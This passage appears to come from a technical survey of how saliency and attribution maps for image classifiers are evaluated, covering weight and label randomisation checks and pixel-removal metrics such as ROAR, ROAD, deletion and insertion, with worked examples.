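Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network, a bird was still recognisable in both methods' maps, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

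The difference arises because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose two pixels have values of 200 and 2, and the trained network's gradients for them are 0.3 and −0.4. Gradient times input gives 60 and −0.8. If random weights change the gradients to −0.2 and 0.5, the products become −40 and 1. Both signs flip, but a heat map that ignores signs highlights the first pixel in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients, and the structure of the image still dominated the product.

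Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients against an earlier workshop version of the research, which had used only absolute values. They identified a second problem with the MNIST results. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives them zero attribution for any network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between maps from different networks. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero in both.

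When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation without signs dropped sharply at the first step and levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying by the image would be expected to produce about that much correlation on its own, since two copies of an image multiplied by unrelated random numbers had an average correlation of 0.42. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero. The attributions also added up to less and less as the network lost its weights, as completeness requires when the class score falls.

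Integrated Gradients attributions depend on the learned weights, but a picture of their absolute values can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly recommended drawing positive and negative attributions separately. They conceded that people usually look at the picture rather than the numbers, and that it was still unclear how viewers would interpret the differences.

### Training on random labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks on this data until the networks predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

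The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape of the digit, though many attributions changed sign.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where its results are hard to interpret. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so even a network that memorises images has to use the digit's pixels. A faithful map could therefore highlight the digit for both networks. The test is more informative about the details of a map, such as which strokes count for or against a class, than about its outline.

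### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so it can't explain a classification. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were also the least sensitive to randomisation. A map that only traces edges will still mark the bird in a photo, so it will seem to confirm a viewer's expectation that the network uses the bird.

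Even a correct gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A one-dimensional version is easy to calculate. Let the filter compute

ReLU(left − 2 × centre + 2 × right)

and apply it to a row of pixels with values 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1. Where the row is uniform, the filter's total is positive and the ReLU is active. A pixel there affects three neighbouring totals, with weights of 1, −2 and 2, so its gradient is 1. When the filter is centred on the last 5, its total is 5 − 10 + 2 = −3 and the ReLU outputs zero. This changes the gradients of the three pixels around the edge to 0, 3 and −1. The map is flat except at the edge, although the filter's weights were chosen arbitrarily.

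Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, used saliency maps as a case study of researchers relying on visual intuition instead of testable claims. People notice edges, and gradient-based methods emphasise them, so the maps tend to match human experience whether or not they reflect the network. If a map highlights a cat's ears, for example, a viewer readily concludes that the ears were decisive. Leavitt and Morcos argued that researchers should treat such an impression as a hypothesis and specify in advance what result would refute it. They also warned that inspecting only a few images invites cherry-picking, even if unintended.

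Leavitt and Morcos cited two experiments on whether the maps help people predict a network's behaviour. In a 2017 experiment with a system that answers questions about pictures, the maps did not improve people's predictions, and in a 2020 experiment on new images they helped only weakly. These experiments tested whether the maps are useful, and even a faithful map could be hard to use. The randomisation tests support their argument more directly, because they show that a map can look right when the network has learned nothing.

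### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple random network. The network has one layer of convolutional filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer that computes the class scores. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero.

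Take one patch y of the image and a random filter w. The ReLU is active only if w · y, the sum of the products of their entries, is positive, which means that the filter somewhat resembles the patch. Any one of these active filters looks like noise, but their average is proportional to y:

E[w | w · y > 0] ∝ y

The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the signal from the class score. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the noise averages out and the image patch reappears. In the ordinary gradient, about half of the signals are negative, so the patch cancels out too, leaving a map of random noise.

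The averaging works with a realistic number of filters because each filter covers only a small patch. For 3×3-pixel patches in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. Without small patches, the method needs far more units. In their experiments, a network in which every hidden unit took the whole image as input gave a worse reconstruction with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

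After training, the map recovers only part of the image. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out and the map looks cleaner. To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into part of the VGG-16 network and left the rest random. The map lost more of the background with each trained convolutional layer. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the final layers made almost no difference. Randomising only the first layer blurred the map, which is further evidence that the complete lack of change in the 2018 tests was an error.

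Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They then compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the gradient maps again differed much more than the guided backpropagation maps. A guided backpropagation map can therefore show which patterns got through the early filters, but it reveals little about why the network chose one class over another.

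### How relevance propagation loses the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found similar failures in several versions of LRP and related methods. One common version passes relevance only along positive contributions, so each layer splits the relevance it receives into non-negative shares. Repeated splitting evens out the differences between classes.

For example, suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. If "cat" starts with all its relevance in the first unit and "dog" with all of it in the second, the two explanations become nearly identical:

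| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.43 |

Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer can then change the overall size of the attributions but not their pattern, and rescaling the map for display removes differences in size.

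Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by starting the backward pass from two random lists of relevances and comparing the results at each layer. For all but two of the modified rules, the cosine similarity between the results reached at least 0.99 on at least some of the networks, where 1 means the same pattern. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way as the other rules, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

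The lost information matters most in a photograph with two objects. The LRP version in the example gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph that showed both animals. Sixt and colleagues suggested that the problem had gone unnoticed because most images in the standard datasets show a single object, and because people can easily blame the network for a strange explanation.

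Some researchers had tried to repair LRP by using the basic rule in the final layers and a modified rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, these maps changed when the weights changed, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. The findings concern particular rules, and Sixt and colleagues noted that methods based on the true gradient or on removing features don't lose information in this way. Sarpong and Commey likewise trace failures of the randomisation test to modified backward rules.

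*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a more favourable interpretation, in which these maps represent the input information the network used rather than the importance of each pixel. This would fit the reports it cites in which such maps revealed that a network relied on a spurious cue. It would also mean that a pixel's brightness doesn't measure its share of the class score.

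### Does the result depend on the task?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but argued that the original experiments couldn't establish whether it did. In most ImageNet photographs, as in MNIST, one centred object determines the label. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so its maps can resemble the trained network's even when the method isn't at fault.

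They designed tasks that required a trained network to use other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. In the third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in all three tasks. For the pair of photographs, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures.

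These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't address its main weakness. The networks that Yona and Greenfeld compared could differ in every layer, and Nie and colleagues' theory and experiments both imply that the map depends on the early filters. A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out in those early layers. The experiments that randomised only the last layers, or computed maps for a different class in the same network, tested whether the map depends on the last layers or on the class. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example maps judged by eye.

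### Noise and partial randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a different objection, which is that the tests reward noisy maps. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the SSIM. The method would get an almost perfect result while explaining nothing. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity after randomisation may partly reflect this. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration had shown that high similarity is meaningful, but the same figures imply that low similarity is easy to achieve.

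Binder and colleagues also pointed out that a network with random top layers still has its learned lower layers. If these do not respond to the surface of a lake, the randomised network won't either, and a faithful map should leave the surface dark both before and after randomisation. Regions with strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose the activations in one region are ten times as large as those in another of the same size, and random weights give the first region a positive total contribution. Their theorem implies that the second region has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

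Binder and colleagues were prompted by a conflict between the randomisation test and another kind of test. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the patches that each method ranked highest and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They concluded that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. This limit is sound, but it doesn't explain why some methods give the same map for a cat and a dog when the network is left intact.

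*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the test in two ways. The first version, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, then compares the original network's average with the randomised network's. As expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, the gradient-based methods did worse than in the original test. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the difference.

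The second version, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. It sorts the attributions into bins by value, calculates the fraction p of pixels in each bin, and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ p log p. The result is

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

so a rise in entropy from 2 to 3 gives 0.5. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently the best. This version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel, but entropy ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the highlights from the cat to the dog without changing their values, the result would be zero.

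Hedström and colleagues also recommended randomising from the bottom layer up, because this order destroys the learned activations first. But it also makes the early filters random from the first step. If a map changes at that point, the test can't show whether the map also depends on the later layers. Guided backpropagation failed on those later layers.

### A necessary condition

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. If two networks use different parts of an image and a method gives both the same map, at least one of the maps is unfaithful. The condition applies only when the networks do use different parts, so the choice of task and any layers that keep their learned weights both matter.

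A map can change with the weights and still be wrong, so passing the test doesn't show that a method is correct. For the linear model f = 3a − 2b, a faulty method might swap the two sensitivities and report −2 for a and 3 for b. Randomizing the weights would change both numbers, so the method would pass even though it assigns each sensitivity to the wrong feature.

Researchers still use the test for new methods and models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the weight and label tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of an image transformer called HiT varied greatly when all its blocks were randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled a network's weights from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. The rank correlations with the original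 map were 0.30 or lower, except for one layer that gave 0.92 when shuffled by itself. The low values show that the method responds to the network, but random noise would have produced them too.

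## Does removing the highlighted features change the prediction?

A map that changes with the network's weights may still highlight the wrong pixels. Removal tests check for this by deleting or replacing the pixels that the map ranks highest and running the network again. If the network relied on those pixels, its output should fall quickly. The procedure resembles occlusion, but it evaluates an existing map instead of producing one.

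### Pixel flipping

The researchers who introduced LRP in 2015 tested it on images whose pixels had only two possible values. They flipped the pixels one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the squares with random colours, in order from most to least relevant. They then averaged the fall in the output f over all the steps:

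AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k replacements, and k runs from 0 to L. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets. They replaced 100 squares in each photograph, or 15.7% of its area, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of the colours chosen. LRP did best on all three datasets, followed by Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional visualisation. On one dataset, SUN397, the plain gradient did worse than a random order. The researchers suggested that its gradients were less meaningful there because the network had trained on a different collection of photographs. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, though they pointed out that the test doesn't assume LRP's conservation property.

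### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) proposed the two versions that became standard. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in order of importance and plots the class probability. The insertion test starts from an image without the evidence and adds the pixels in the same order. The paper argued that these tests are better than human ratings at finding the true cause of a decision, because they don't depend on what people expect the cause to be.

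Suppose a photograph has four patches, and two maps rank them differently. Deleting the patches in each map's order gives these outputs:

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

To find the area under each curve, we average each pair of neighbouring outputs and then average the four results. The area is (0.65 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1)/4 = 0.30 for map A and (0.875 + 0.825 + 0.65 + 0.3)/4 ≈ 0.66 for map B. Map A scores better because its area is lower.

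If map B ranks the patches in the opposite order to map A, we can also work out the insertion curves. Adding the patches in map A's order gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, which is map B's deletion curve in reverse. The area is 0.66, and a higher area is better for insertion, so map A scores better again. In general, inserting pixels from the top of a ranking gives the reverse of the curve for deleting them from the bottom, as long as both tests use the same replacement. They usually use different ones, most often black for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion.

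The two tests can therefore favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion tends to reward sharp maps, while insertion rewards more spread-out maps because they add useful secondary evidence sooner. The paper preferred deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts from an image nothing like it. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method did best on deletion, and RISE did best on insertion.

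### The off-distribution objection

When map A's first patch turns black, the output drops from 0.9 to 0.4. The patch may have contained the dog's face, which the network needed. But a photograph with a black square in it is also off-distribution, so the square itself may have caused the drop, and the curve would look the same either way.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two causes by training new networks on images with gaps. They called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

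1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the process with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The gaps are no longer outside the new network's training distribution. If its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels must have contained information that the network couldn't get from the rest of the image.

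Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each condition. As a control, they also removed pixels at random. When 90% of the pixels were removed this way, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the original network's drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

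### Most methods did no better than chance

Without retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy quickly, so all three methods seemed to work. With retraining, removing those pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and often less. This held for all three datasets and every percentage of pixels removed. The three methods also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, and it made the results worse for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

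Only two kinds of method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat the random order. SmoothGrad averages the maps of noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, and another has 1 and 1. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, so the second pixel ranks higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher. Squaring a single map brought only a small improvement.

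Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why the two methods did so well, but they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Later research suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, but the maps explain the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or the same information may exist elsewhere in the image.

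The second possibility can make a correct map look bad. Suppose every negative film review in a dataset contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and a network uses only "dreadful". A faithful map highlights that word. When we delete it and retrain, the new network learns to use "awful" and is just as accurate, so the map scores poorly. To address this, Hooker and colleagues tested several removal percentages and looked for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy of the information disappears. This can reveal that there were copies, but not which one the original network used.

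They also validated ROAR on artificial data, and the example shows how far the information in the data can differ from what a model uses. Each data point has 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of the list a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features depend on z. The random number η adds noise to all 16 features in fixed proportions d, and ε adds a little independent noise to each. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

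They took this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model fitted to these data generally gives weight to the 12 uninformative features as well, because they help it estimate the noise η and subtract it. The original model did use these features, and deleting them disrupted its calculation. A retrained model can cancel most of the noise with the four remaining features. ROAR correctly identified which features contain information about the label, but the original model also used others.

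### Clues in the shape of the gaps

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with ROAR. The gaps it leaves can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a gap in the same place. The retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

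To find out how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the shapes of the gaps alone. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The best of these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images. Removing pixels in a random order leaves no such clues, which may partly explain why several methods did worse than random in ROAR.

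Their analysis uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ is the altered image. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is what the mask adds once the altered image is known. If every gap has the same fixed colour, the mask is easy to read off from the image, so the third term is zero and the information in the mask counts in full toward the left side.

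Their solution, a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to find by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have values of 60, 60, 90 and 90, and so do the diagonal ones, the pixel becomes 300/6 + 300/12 = 75. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

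Rong and colleagues compared eight methods by removing pixels from the top of each ranking and, separately, from the bottom. A good method should do well in both tests. With a fixed colour and retraining, the results of the two tests were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new replacement, the correlation rose to 0.61. With the fixed colour, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies was the worst of four variants when they removed the top pixels and the best when they removed the bottom ones. With the new replacement, it was the best in both tests. The data and the maps were the same, so the fill colour had caused its last place.

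Retraining also became almost unnecessary, so ROAD skips it. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the top-ranked features were removed first and 0.94 when the bottom-ranked ones were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when a fixed colour replaced the removed features. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and it means the test is run on the original network rather than a retrained one. Agreement between the two removal orders is only indirect evidence that the results are right, since two tests can share a bias.

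### Blurred maps get better results

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) identified such a bias in a workshop paper, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They started from the data processing inequality, which implies that altering a map without using the network or the image can't add information about the network. If such a change improves the ROAR result, the improvement doesn't prove that the map has become more informative.

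A map can get a better ROAR score than another map even if it contains no information about the model. In an example with two features, each feature is a coin flip and the label is the same as the first. One map ranks the first feature higher half the time and the second higher the other half, depending on the model. ROAR removes the higher-ranked feature, and a retrained model is then right 75% of the time on average. Another map always ranks the first feature higher, whatever the model does. Accuracy then falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

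To show that shape matters in real images, Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used a network to choose the pixels. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
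| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A network can often infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing rectangle. Hooker and colleagues' random control removed scattered pixels, and a random rectangle would have been much harder to beat. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of the removed regions.

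Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps and repeated the test. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal percentages. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78. Some of these improvements were very small, and they varied across datasets and methods.

A more charitable explanation for part of this is that blurring, though it can't add information, can make existing information easier to use, just as averaging noisy measurements gives a better estimate. A blurred map might therefore be a better ranking of the regions that the network uses. This explanation doesn't apply to the comparison of rectangles and pixels, because neither order contained any information about a network.

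### Choosing a replacement

Two 2026 studies tested how much the choice of replacement values affects the comparison of attribution methods. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared zeros, a version of ROAD's averages and a new method, adversarial information masking, on images, sounds and recordings of brain activity. The new method first makes small changes to the whole input that are designed to make the network fail, then copies the changed values into only the features being removed.

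How the removed features were replaced often determined which attribution method ranked as most faithful. Hsieh and colleagues summarised the results for six kinds of feature, such as image pixels or sound frequencies. Replacing features with zeros and replacing them with averages gave the same best method for four of the six, while adversarial masking gave a different best method from both every time.

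They therefore tested the replacements too. With random attributions, removing features from the top of the ranking should have the same effect as removing them from the bottom, so any consistent difference is an artefact. Adversarial masking generally produced a difference closer to zero than the alternatives did. It also gave the most consistent rankings from top and bottom in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type.

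Adversarial masking probably produces fewer artefacts than deletion, but it also measures something different. For f = 3a − 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, setting a to zero changes the output by 3 and setting b to zero changes it by 8, so b matters more. If an adversary can change each feature by only 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b, so a matters more. Maps of sensitivity therefore score better under small adversarial changes, and maps of contribution score better under deletion. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about which method is best.

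Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They replaced patches with very dark values, very bright values or the lowest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, in which the transformer's attention layers ignore the patch, so nothing has to take its place. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better:

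| Method | Dark | Lowest value | Bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, the best method was barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The dark value was outside the range of every scan in the test set, and the output fell quickly no matter which patches were darkened. Attention masking separated the methods from the random order much more clearly.

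The same two methods came first in all four columns of Poolpol and colleagues' table, and the differences between those two were tiny. The table therefore supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, which was that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The replacement had a much larger effect on whether the test could detect any advantage over chance. The study covers only one network, which classified 57% of the test scans correctly.

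The researchers also found that the deletion test puts maps that aren't specific to a class, such as attention weights, at a disadvantage, because it measures the output for one class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475 (lower is better). The transformer's last-layer attention weights, which are the same for every class, scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from using maps specific to one class.

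### Why the metrics disagree

Some disagreement would remain even with better replacements, because the metrics test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues sorted eight published metrics into three groups. The first group checks whether the attributions predict how much the output changes. The second, which includes AOPC, checks whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the output. The third, which includes insertion, checks whether the highlighted features are enough to keep the output high, or whether the others can change without affecting it.

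Rescaling an attribution shows how the first two groups differ. Multiplying every number in it by ten doesn't change the order of the features or the deletion curve, but the attribution now predicts changes ten times as large. Infidelity, a metric in the first group, averages the squared errors of these predictions, so an attribution that was accurate would now score very badly.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this kind of disagreement from measurement error. Better measurement would bring two imperfect measures of the same quantity closer together, but it won't reconcile infidelity and deletion, because they define different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is a matter of definition or a source of measurement error. In a loan decision, the profile of an approved applicant may be part of the question we want answered. In a photograph, black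 is usually only a stand-in for "absent", and it causes measurement error if it is a bad one.

Measurement error can at least be studied. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrowed a technique from psychology, where researchers also have to assess tests without knowing the right answers. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and asked how well the judges agree. Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

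α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and an alpha near 0 means the rankings are random. A metric with a low alpha is of little use for choosing a method, because the top-ranked method will probably change with the next image. A high alpha doesn't make a metric valid, though, since a metric that always ranked the blurriest map highest would also be perfectly reliable.

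In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) tested many methods and metrics and concluded that existing evaluations don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, partly because each metric has hidden assumptions. Researchers still use deletion and insertion. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) reports both but calls them imperfect because they use inputs the model has never seen. It also tests whether the map locates the object, which avoids that problem but penalises a faithful map if the network relies on the background.

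### Methods that optimise the metric

Zhang and colleagues also complained that the metrics aren't differentiable. Deletion and insertion depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a small change to the map usually has no effect on the score, but the score jumps when two pixels swap places. This makes it hard to train a network to produce maps that score well. Two research groups solved this problem in 2026.

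In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) replaced the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can be, for example, 70% deleted, so the result changes smoothly with the map. They trained a separate network, AHA, to produce maps with a low deletion area and a high insertion area for an image transformer. AHA can also adjust each map in a few further steps. The table compares AHA with three other methods. Metric-Driven Attributions also optimises the two metrics, but searches separately for each image. TIS removes sets of image patches and observes the effect.

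| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| AHA with three further steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% |

The last column shows average drop, a metric that neither AHA nor Metric-Driven Attributions optimises. It measures how far the output falls when each part of the image is dimmed according to the map. Metric-Driven Attributions beats Integrated Gradients on both of the metrics that it optimises, but its average drop is more than twice as large. TIS, which optimises none of the three metrics, has the smallest drop. These results show that success on deletion and insertion needn't carry over to a related test. They don't prove that the optimised maps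 are less faithful, because average drop depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. *SVD-Fusion CAM* also stopped reporting average drop because other researchers had found a flaw in it.

Schinagl and colleagues warned that training on individual pixels could lead AHA to exploit weaknesses of the network instead of finding the evidence it uses. To prevent this, they ranked larger regions during training, varied the regions' size and position at random, and penalised isolated bright spots. They also described deletion and insertion as proxies for explanation quality, and reported that the results held on other metrics, including ROAD.

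Møller, Ibragimov and Igel introduced a similar method, called Ra-NEM, in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026). They measured faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area and tested nine methods on four image networks. Ra-NEM had the highest average score, 0.494, and the next best was 0.455. It came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Ra-NEM can score below RISE on the metric it optimises because it predicts the map for a new image from what it learned on training images, while RISE tests each new image directly.

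Møller and colleagues also tested Ra-NEM on the network ResNet-50 by deleting pixels in the order it ranked them. They had to remove 17% of the image before the predicted class changed, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. On another network, Ra-NEM outperformed both methods whether the deleted pixels were replaced with noise, zeros or a blur, although its result varied from 0.261 to 0.466. The maps also changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the network's weights. The deletion checks are not fully independent of Ra-NEM's training, which used all three replacements, including the zeros used in the ResNet-50 check. Random noise would also pass the randomisation test.

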